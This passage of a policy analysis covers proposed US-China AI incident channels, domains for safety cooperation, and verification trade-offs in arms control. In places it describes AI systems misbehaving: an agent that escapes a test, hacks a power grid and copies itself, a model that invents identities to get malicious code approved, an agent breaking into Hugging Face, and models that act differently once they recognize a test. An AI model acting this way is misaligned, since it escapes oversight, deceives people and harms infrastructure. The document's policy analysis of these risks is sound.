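None of this requires the sender to reveal how the model works. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, similarly said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive, EconoTimes reports. Deciding what to share is harder when an agent got in through a previously unknown software flaw. Describing the flaw would help the victim fix it, but would also let the recipient's hackers use it against everyone else with the same software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a notice about a safety incident could be translated as one about a security incident, which sounds much more like an attack.

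### Whether anyone answers

The US and China have had crisis lines since the 1990s. When they have failed, it has usually been because the Chinese side did not pick up. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, a retired admiral who knew the Chinese military well, could not get his calls answered for hours.

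The two defense ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. But Beijing declined, and its defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere.

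The balloon is an especially useful case because the two governments disagreed about whether it was an accident. Beijing described it as a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. Washington called it a spy balloon, though American officials later told reporters that the weather might have pushed it off its intended path. Both accounts may have been partly right. But China offered its explanation only after the Pentagon disclosed the balloon, and by then few people in Washington were inclined to believe it.

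Calls have sometimes gone through. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, who took the call. The two men already knew each other, and Milley was calling to reassure Li rather than to demand an explanation.

Analysts usually give two reasons for the silences. Chinese officers often cannot respond until the party leadership has settled on a position, which takes time even when a quick answer is needed. Beijing has also been wary of crisis lines, arguing that they encourage American ships and planes to operate close to China by making it safer to do so.

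An AI alert should partly avoid both problems. The sender would be reporting its own failure, so the recipient would not have to justify anything, and a written message would not require anyone to be ready to talk. Washington and Moscow made their 1963 hotline a teletype link because written messages gave leaders time to translate and think. The recipient does need a duty officer who can read the alert at any hour, understand it, and wake someone who can act on it. Giving the job to someone with technical training but no access to senior officials would repeat much of what went wrong in 2001.

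### Clarification and follow-up

After the first message, the recipient will have questions that only the company's engineers can answer, such as whether the agent copied itself anywhere or could have altered files as well as read them. Those engineers may be unable to talk freely. Asia Society describes a 2026 order in which the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model. An engineer would have good reason to consult a lawyer before explaining to Chinese officials how such a model behaves. The governments could settle this beforehand by listing what a company may disclose in an emergency.

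CAISI could relay the answers, but its position is unsteady. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the center's new head in April 2026, after four days in the job, because he had worked at Anthropic, and officials reportedly told the center in June to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department is a steadier source of expertise on nuclear and radiological risks, and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for them in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

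Follow-up matters mostly because it affects the next alert. If Washington used a Chinese notification to justify sanctions, Beijing would be unlikely to send another. The two governments could promise not to use alerts this way, although the promise would not bind Congress. They could also review each incident together afterward and keep a shared record of which statements proved true.

### A worked case: an agent in a power company's network

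Suppose an American company leaves an AI agent running a test late one evening in California. The agent finds a way onto the open internet and, while looking for data to help with its task, breaks into the network of a power company in Guangdong, where it is early afternoon. Staff there notice strange logins on machines close to the grid controls, and their report reaches Beijing within an hour.

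Chinese officials can disconnect the machines and cancel the passwords without knowing who is responsible, and that decision is urgent. The decision to retaliate is not urgent, and they need to know who is responsible before they make it. A channel is useful if it delays that second decision long enough for evidence to arrive.

Network evidence will be ambiguous about whether an incident was an accident or an attack. A skilled attacker could make an operation look like an accident by having an agent try hundreds of unrelated targets and make no effort to hide. An agent that goes straight for the grid and covers its tracks looks like an attack, but deception no longer shows that a human was in charge. ChinaTechNews describes a British security test, revealed in August 2026, in which an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

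Much therefore depends on the American message and when it arrives. Its value as evidence depends on how much more likely a government is to send it after a real accident than to cover up an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially think an attack is four times as likely as an accident. If they judge the message ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the odds become ten to four in favor of an accident, or about 71 percent. If an attacker would be just as likely to send it, the odds stay at four to one against an accident. A denial that arrives after Beijing has complained is weak evidence because almost any government would send one.

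An early alert is more convincing, particularly when it includes something an attacker would want to keep secret. Washington could name two other Chinese companies that the agent had entered unnoticed. It could also say when the company running the agent would shut it down, so that Chinese engineers could check whether the activity stopped then. But if the agent had already copied itself to a rented server, the intrusions would continue and Washington would appear to have lied. The message should therefore separate what the company has confirmed from what it expects.

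Even a perfect alert could not rule out a cover story. An intelligence agency could break into a power grid and have its government report an accident. The agency could not do this often, because repeated accidents involving power companies would soon stop being believable. A shared record of past incidents would make the pattern easier to see.

The case gets harder if the countries are reversed and the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model. The developer has no logs, the person running the agent may be in a third country, and Beijing may learn of the break-in only from Washington. It is doubtful that this would count as an incident involving China's models in Bessent's sense. American officials may also have made up their minds already, since Bessent told CNBC in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. China probably wouldn't self-report in that situation,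 so the United States would need to use the channel to ask about the break-in, and China would need to answer.

### What reformers would build first

Xiao would start with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a more formal crisis mechanism as the dialogue matures. Both governments could set these up within weeks, but their usefulness would depend on their staff's access to people in power. Asia Society argues that approval by leaders alone produces "a channel rather than a process". In its history of the 2024 Geneva talks, generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the American side without the backing of institutions that had technical capacity and authority over frontier models, and the arrangement did not survive the change of administration.

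*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would write shared definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defense channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

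Godek and Elmgren model the channel on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They infer from it that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The record is more mixed. Beijing suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The balloon crossed the United States during the suspension, which shows that even a long-running channel can be unavailable when it is needed.

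Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also wants the two countries to agree on which incidents call for an alert and how each should respond to one, according to EconoTimes. LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. Those contacts eventually went well beyond an emergency hotline. From 1988 the two governments ran Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchanged routine notices about missile launches and treaty inspections around the clock, so they had seen thousands of ordinary messages by the time an unusual one arrived. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

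For AI, this favors starting with Xiao's contact points but using them daily. Full definitions may take a long time, since Asia Society expects the wider process to need at least one to two years. In the meantime, the two contact points could exchange test messages and report minor incidents that would embarrass neither side. They could also rehearse a case like the one in Guangdong, with a technical officer and someone from the leader's staff on each side. If Beijing stopped answering the test messages during a quarrel over chips or Taiwan, Washington would at least know that before an emergency.

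## Which AI domains proponents would set aside for cooperation

A cooperative carve-out covers work that the two governments would do together before something goes wrong, whereas an incident channel is for use afterward. Proponents most often name the misuse of models by terrorists and criminals, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and methods for finding out whether a new model is dangerous. They agree much less on whether to include accidental military escalation, market crashes, job loss and the protection of children.

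### Four proponents' lists

Sullivan's list is one of the widest among the American proponents. Besides terrorist attacks, accidental escalation, market crashes and misaligned systems, it includes disinformation campaigns and lethal drones. He also wants the two countries to discuss how AI could help with problems such as climate change and public health. Rudd had already set aside finance, pandemics and climate for cooperation, so part of Sullivan's list applies AI to areas Rudd had named.

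In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes a much shorter list. The talks would cover only the most extreme risks and begin with how to test models for them. AI tests are immature and mostly unstandardized, and a model can change after its release, when its developer updates it or users discover new abilities. The two governments could start by comparing how they organize red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

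MacCarthy and Schonander would also limit cooperation to a short list of problems that engineers can treat as technical. They name AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and reliability failures such as defective code that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Their proposed expert exchanges would also cover alignment work.

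Xiao takes three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The first is misuse by non-state actors, which includes deepfakes, fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second is malfunction of frontier models, where she sees room for common approaches to testing, incident reporting and release. The third is systemic risk, which covers wider effects on society such as harm to children and job losses.

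| Domain | Sullivan | Singer | MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes, by non-state groups | Yes, if extreme | Yes | Yes, among the first subjects |
| Biological and similar weapons | Yes | Yes, if extreme | Yes | Yes, among the first subjects |
| Testing methods | Not listed | Yes, the starting point | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes, in the longer term | Not named | Through alignment and control techniques | Under malfunction |
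| Unreliable models | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, where critical infrastructure is at risk | Under malfunction |
| Accidental military escalation | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | As a reason for incident channels |
| Disinformation, deepfakes, fraud | Disinformation | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Financial instability | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Children, jobs, education | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, the least sensitive |
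| Climate and public health | Yes, as opportunities | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The official agenda has moved toward Singer's list. In May 2026, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. ChinaTechNews reports that by November he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But the September agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, which leaves room for subjects like climate and health.

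### Four tests for a domain

Proponents rarely explain in full how they chose their subjects. Most of their arguments rely on some combination of four questions:

- Does the risk harm both countries?
- Is each country unable to manage it alone?
- Can they cooperate without giving either one much of a competitive advantage?
- Can talks begin without inspections?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. Shared harm of this kind is a stronger condition than both countries being vulnerable to the same thing. Each country would suffer if its own power grid failed, but in a war over Taiwan each might welcome the failure of the other's. A carve-out has a much firmer basis when each government is worse off if the other gets into trouble.

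Singer focuses on kinds of misuse that call for cooperation because neither government can contain them alone. If American companies refuse to help someone make a pathogen but a Chinese open-weight model will help, the refusals achieve little. Protecting children is different because each government can pass its own laws. Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China already has strict rules for companion chatbots.

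*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but comparing the two gains is a sensible way to judge a proposal. The comparison is often uncomfortable because safety technology is frequently dual use, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI systems safer, and it then helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots.

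Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster called for distinguishing genuine security threats from mere technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The two governments would probably draw that line in different places. Some American officials, for example, see China's open-weight models as a security problem, while Beijing sees them as a commercial strategy. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, argues that both countries have a converging interest in overseeing the most capable open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome technical work to make such models more secure, but they warn Washington against using the talks to push China into restricting them.

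Talks can be informative even without inspections. Sheehan thinks they can build confidence that the other side understands a risk, even when there is no reason to trust its intentions. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, a detailed conversation often shows whether anyone there has thought seriously about it. Even if a domain is easy to start on, cooperation may become harder later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

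### How each domain does

Biological misuse of AI is the strongest candidate for cooperation. A pathogen could spread to both countries no matter who released it, and a terrorist could use either country's models to help develop one. Officials can discuss safeguards without visiting each other's laboratories. The main difficulty is that a good test of whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge may contain some of that knowledge.

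For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to score 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six worked on Track 2 talks or AI safety. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on the chance that a dialogue would make meaningful progress, and again on its importance in reducing serious risks. Four topics had the highest combined scores: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats from AI models; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The former officials were more doubtful, and did not think progress was more likely than not on either of the biological topics. Kimmel found the participants through professional connections and referrals, so the poll is useful mainly as a record of what some well-placed people think.

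Loss of control also harms both sides, and each depends on the other's precautions. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting it in Shanghai and Beijing as a risk that neither country can manage alone. The Center for American Progress would put it at the top of the agenda. It argues that China has self-interested reasons to cooperate, because an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It adds that Beijing probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American company in a hurry than from a Chinese one.

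It is less clear whether cooperation on control would give away an advantage. The Center for American Progress thinks it wouldn't in the long run, because a country that keeps its best control methods secret makes it more likely that someone else builds an uncontrollable model. This argument is convincing for methods that only detect a dangerous system, but a method that lets a company trust its AI agents with longer and more valuable work could also be worth a lot of money. Testing looks like a safer place to begin. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to evaluate models that may behave differently once they recognize a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

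Ordinary reliability is easy to discuss but is a weaker candidate for cooperation. Each country already wants its own models to work properly and can do most of the work itself. A more reliable model is also a better product, so sharing the best methods would help a competitor. MacCarthy and Schonander partly avoid this problem by concentrating on failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Even so, a blackout in China caused by a faulty Chinese model would mostly be China's problem, unless Beijing mistook the failure for an American attack.

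Neither military can prevent an accidental war by itself, which gives them a reason to cooperate, but both keep their AI systems secret and hope to gain an advantage from them. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, argues in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) that the two countries should first deepen the principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks or technical cooperation.

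The two presidents have mostly kept to general principles. After they met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions," AsiaOne reports. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi speaking more generally about guarding against AI security risks and keeping AI under human control. Such a statement requires no inspection, but it does little to show how either military would handle a particular weapon.

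Financial instability is, in theory, a reasonably good candidate for cooperation, because a crash in one country could hurt the other and regulators could describe their safeguards without revealing much about a frontier model. But Sullivan is the only one of the four who lists it. A likely reason is that each country can do a good deal alone, for instance by halting trading when prices fall too fast.

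Jobs, education and child safety are also easy to discuss, and cooperation on them would give away very little, but neither government really needs the other's help. Cooperation on climate and health would use AI as a tool rather than address its dangers. Better storm forecasts, for example, would be worth having but would not make anyone's models safer. One of Sun's proposed pilot projects, a public health early-warning system, might still help with AI risk, because it could detect an outbreak whether or not someone had used AI to cause it.

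Fraud is a modest but promising area for cooperation because online criminals work across borders and the two governments already work together against them. According to Xinhua, Xi said at Shenzhen that this work had produced positive results and could go further. Disinformation is less promising because governments spread it too.

### Why cyber is the hardest case

Every proponent in the table includes cyberattacks, and the argument for cooperation is simple as long as the attacker is a criminal gang. Chinese and American organizations run much of the same software, so a flaw discovered by AI can expose both countries. Singer noted that frontier models had already found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

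But the governments asking for protection also carry out attacks. Chinese state hackers spent years inside American infrastructure in the Volt Typhoon campaign, and American agencies conduct their own offensive operations. When either government learns of an unknown flaw, it can report it so that everyone can fix it, or keep it secret for later use. Sharing advice on spotting AI-run intrusions would help the other country's defenders but also teach its hackers what to avoid.

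The talks can provide intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who argued that without dialogue Washington would lose its ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it." This argument may well persuade sceptical Americans, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to disclose very little in the talks.

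The answers to the four questions therefore conflict on cyber. Both countries are exposed to criminals and runaway agents, which favors cooperation, but each government also benefits from its own hacking, which counts against most of the useful exchanges. Limiting the talks to non-state attackers helps less than it seems to, because gangs and intelligence services can use the same models to exploit the same flaws.

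Cooperation is more plausible where the help is available to everyone. In Kimmel's poll, the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use. A published fix protects everyone who installs it, and neither government has to describe its own networks. Each government could still keep secret the flaws it most wanted to exploit, and attackers can study a fix to learn how to break into systems that lack it.

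According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anyone could download the model, so the two governments did not need to arrange this. This small example suggests that some cyber cooperation can happen without either side revealing much, though probably not the kind that would expose Volt Typhoon or its American equivalents.

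### What the two countries' own documents had in common

To find subjects for dialogue, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, instead looked for common ground in what each country's government and companies had written about AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country told its own public.

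Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line in the original languages. They marked 430 passages (241 Chinese and 189 American) about AI risks or ways of governing AI, using categories adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents. They then rated the overlap in each category as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed partially but with important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two authors made these judgments separately and discussed disagreements, but the team did not formally measure how consistently different readers coded the passages.

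The overlap was strongest on fairly mild subjects. Both countries worried about unreliable systems and users who lack basic information about the AI they are using. Both also favored consulting a range of companies, experts and officials, and using AI to improve safety, for example by finding software flaws. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, model testing, outside audits and watermarking. It was weak on privacy and legal liability.

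A US–China agreement to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as chemical risks, may not amount to much, because the two sides could easily run quite different tests. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute was testing models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed them as a kind of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard and then removed the reference from a later draft.

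Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Their American evidence also depends heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese evidence is also out of date, and the moderate rating for dangerous capabilities may well be too low now. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has since built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's. According to Xiao, Xi devoted one of the four parts of a major speech in July 2026 to AI safety.

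Their recommendations are probably more durable than the ratings, because they match each subject to a suitable forum. The official dialogue would cover tests for security-related capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI away from non-state groups. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and an existing industry coalition would bring Chinese companies into its work on labeling AI-generated content. Track 2 talks would discuss newer ideas, such as registering powerful models.

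### A narrow list or a broad one

Supporters of a narrow list worry that a broad one would fill meetings without reducing any serious risk. Singer says the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the Americans came for a technical conversation about extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Kimmel recalls earlier dialogues that turned into exchanges of grievances, and reports the hawks' complaint that both governments may want only an announcement for a summit document. A joint program on children and AI would provide such an announcement.

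Proponents of a broader list expect cooperation on easy subjects to make cooperation on difficult ones possible. Xiao suggests Beijing and Washington could most easily show goodwill on systemic risks, which probably raise the fewest political objections. Sun hopes dialogue on ethics would build mutual trust and joint work on climate or health would modestly improve the overall relationship. Sun also expects nuclear and other strategic issues to remain too sensitive for much transparency in the near term, so cooperation limited to the gravest dangers could stall.

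Some in China also suspect that a list of extreme risks would mostly serve American aims. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts a limited list of high-risk subjects but says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She warns against using AI security as a blanket reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange and other civilian activity. Xiao notes that Beijing is partly responsible for the imbalance because it has not published a clear agenda and has let the United States shape many of the proposed topics.

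This disagreement is not simply between Americans and Chinese. Sullivan's list is broad, while in May Xiao called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and asked for cooperation on narrow areas of shared risk. Her September essay includes wider categories, but she still describes misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

Past dialogues give limited support to the idea that goodwill built on easy subjects extends to hard ones. Rudd cited climate change as an example of an area to set aside for cooperation, yet Beijing suspended climate talks along with military ones after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. The best evidence for starting with almost any subject comes from RAND, which found that earlier engagement helped the United States and the Soviet Union share nuclear safety technology, and that a lack of it hindered similar efforts with China and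 Pakistan.

Talks about schools and chatbots would mostly give education officials experience working with each other, while the people who test models for dangerous biology would remain strangers. It would make more sense to begin with an easy subject from the narrow list, such as open-source software fixes or common terms for AI incidents. The narrow list is therefore the better agenda for the main official dialogue. Other ministries can discuss jobs and children separately, whenever they like.

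### What nearly all the lists include and leave out

Nearly all the lists include misuse by non-state actors, with biological weapons and cyberattacks as the usual examples. Most also include methods for testing advanced models and some way to report serious incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which deals with international cooperation more generally, suggests a similar starting point: AI agents, high-risk applications, cyber and fraud-related misuse, critical systems and biosecurity.

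Proponents' lists of areas for cooperation almost always omit chips, access to American models, and censorship, on which Kimmel expects the two sides never to agree. Few proponents would ask either country to limit how capable its models become, though the Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss slowing development at the frontier. The lists also include little about what the two countries' own hackers and soldiers do with AI, apart from statements about human control and a few proposals such as Xiao's protected infrastructure. Most proposed cooperation targets terrorists, criminals and faulty models, leaving the threats that Washington and Beijing pose to each other mainly to red lines and deterrence.

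## How rivals can share and check safety measures without exposing secrets

A government that wants to convince a rival that its AI is safe has to reveal information that the rival may be able to use for other purposes. If American officials explain how they test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, Chinese laboratories could use the explanation to make their own models safer, or to learn which questions draw out that knowledge. An inspector who confirms that a data center is not training a forbidden model also sees its security systems and wiring. Checking is harder than sharing because a government can choose what to put in a briefing, but an inspection that leaves out whatever the host would rather not show will not convince anyone.

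### Which research is safe to share

Washington has helped an enemy with safety technology before. In the early 1960s it gave Moscow basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for parts of AI safety research with similar properties. They weighed four risks of working with a rival:

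- The work could advance what AI can do everywhere, including dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the work.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. Researchers studying AI cyberattacks on a power grid, for instance, may need to know the grid's weak points.
- It could give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

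They then applied these risks to four areas of research. They judged methods for verifying claims about AI to be fairly low-risk because, for example, proving how much computing a training run used does not make the model any better. Their main worry is that a hidden flaw could let one country fake compliance, so they suggest developing the methods openly and paying people to find such flaws. They also considered shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, to be low-risk because these mostly record what both sides already know, though governments do try to steer standards to favor their own companies.

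Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations, but they expect it to be more difficult. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train models for other purposes. Evaluators need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and these can also improve the model for everyone. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers have since built this approach into their reasoning models.

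The ranking is based on argument rather than measurement. It leaves out benefits, so it identifies where cooperation would be least risky but not where it would do the most good. It also covers research on verification, which is much easier to agree to than verification itself. Two countries can design a sensor together without either installing it in a working data center. Even the research carries a risk, since a published method may also help people evade it, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

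### A worked example: testing for biological risk

Singer co-wrote Bucknall's paper, which puts testing among the harder areas, yet his own proposal for the official talks begins with testing. His limits on disclosure explain most of the difference.

Suppose American and Chinese officials meet to compare how they test models for help with biological weapons. Singer would have them discuss how to structure a red team. The Americans might explain:

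- what mix of biologists, security specialists and ordinary users they recruit, and how long the testing lasts;
- how they compare people using the model with people using only a search engine;
- who grades the answers, and what result would delay a release;
- when they repeat the test after an update.

Singer wants both sides to withhold their methods for prompting models to disclose sensitive data, along with the specialist knowledge that goes into models in dual-use areas such as biology. In practice, each side would have to keep its test questions, the model answers and the prompts that worked secret. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may well defeat another's. Sharing a precise score for a dangerous ability would also help anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Singer wants the US government to prepare with the AI companies, which know best what would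 reveal their intellectual property, but to keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

What remains of Singer's proposal is closer to a protocol than to a joint evaluation, so it fits the joint paper's ranking after all. But the Chinese officials would learn only that the Americans follow a careful procedure. They could not tell whether the test was any good, because a well-organized red team can still ask easy questions.

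As a partial remedy, each country could run its own secret test on the same open-weight model and exchange only an overall rating. If the ratings were far apart, both sides would know that at least one test needed work. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early prototypes of secure evaluation systems that keep test data private. A mature version might let one country run its questions on the other's model while keeping both the questions and the model secret.

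### Where "verify" alone works

Exchanges like this do not show whether a laboratory follows the procedure it describes. Rudd shortened Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify" to "verify" alone, which in practice means relying on satellites, intercepted communications and spies. This suits governments that want to protect their secrets, because neither has to let inspectors in.

Two of the differences Sullivan sees between AI and nuclear arms control count directly against Rudd's principle. The first is that algorithms are hard to count, and even someone with a copy of one may not discover everything it can do. Dual use is as serious a problem, because an analyst who finds a data center still cannot tell whether its models are designing medicines or weapons. Uncertainty about how far AI will advance would take longer to cause trouble, but it could eventually leave an agreement monitoring the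 wrong things.

The other differences weaken the principle less. Each government has some reason to be honest about how it guards against terrorists and misaligned systems. American AI companies also publish research and employ people who talk to journalists, which helps foreign observers.

That openness is lopsided. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that American companies would largely obey an AI agreement because courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The claim about China is a prediction of Beijing's intentions, which NIPP supports with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. Even if NIPP is right, that is a reason to prefer limits that Washington can check for itself. Some of those exist, since American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and test its safeguards, the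 victims of a blackout notice it at once, and the largest data centers are visible from orbit.

### Why letting inspectors in can make a deal impossible

The obvious remedy for what satellites miss is to invite the other side in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom do. In their model, one state could arm in secret. The other watches it, and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. The argument runs as follows:

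1. Without a deal, the first state arms and the second may respond, which is expensive for both.
2. A deal saves those costs, and the savings can reward the first state for not arming.
3. That state will cheat anyway if the gain from arming outweighs the risk of losing its reward. The chance of detection therefore has to reach some minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.
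4. If the second state's own intelligence is good enough, a "closed" deal works without inspectors. Rudd's framework relies entirely on closed deals.
5. If it isn't good enough, the first state has to open up. Inspectors then see more than the forbidden weapons, including weak points in its defenses.
6. Beyond some level of openness, the second state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. This maximum is the security requirement.
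7. When the minimum in step 3 is higher than the maximum in step 6, no deal is possible.

Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition for a closed deal is:

(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves, *G* is what the cheater gains by becoming armed rather than being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. With the invented values *p* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9*d*, so detection has to work at least a third of the time. Raising *G* alone to 90 increases that minimum to about 78 percent. An agreement therefore needs much closer monitoring when the capability it limits would be decisive rather than just useful.

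Coe and Vaynman also find that the obstacle to a deal is what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is arming. If inspections revealed only that, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and that contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were.

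For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what the two countries try to limit. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes a few large and slow plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which a small team could do at any of many bases. Training a frontier model resembles producing nuclear material because it occupies a great many chips for months. Adapting a finished model for cyberattacks is more like assembling the bomb. A limit on training would be easier to check, but inspectors would have to enter buildings that hold some of the most valuable secrets in either economy.

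Coe and Vaynman's model may even be too optimistic when applied to AI, because it assumes that monitors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that did not happen. Monitors of AI would probably raise false alarms fairly often, since forbidden work can look very similar to ordinary work.

### Why AI looks like the worst case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the trade-off to two properties of a technology. One is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armies and businesses use it, which determines how much an inspector would learn by accident. They sorted 24 weapons technologies by these properties and compared the results with the history of attempts to control them:

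- Technologies that are easy to distinguish and have few uses, such as long-range missiles since about 1970, give negotiators the least trouble.
- Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. It has few uses, however, so governments could accept inspectors who would learn little about the rest of their armed forces.
- Warships and aircraft have many uses but are easy to distinguish. Governments have limited them by relying on their own intelligence or on tightly restricted inspections.
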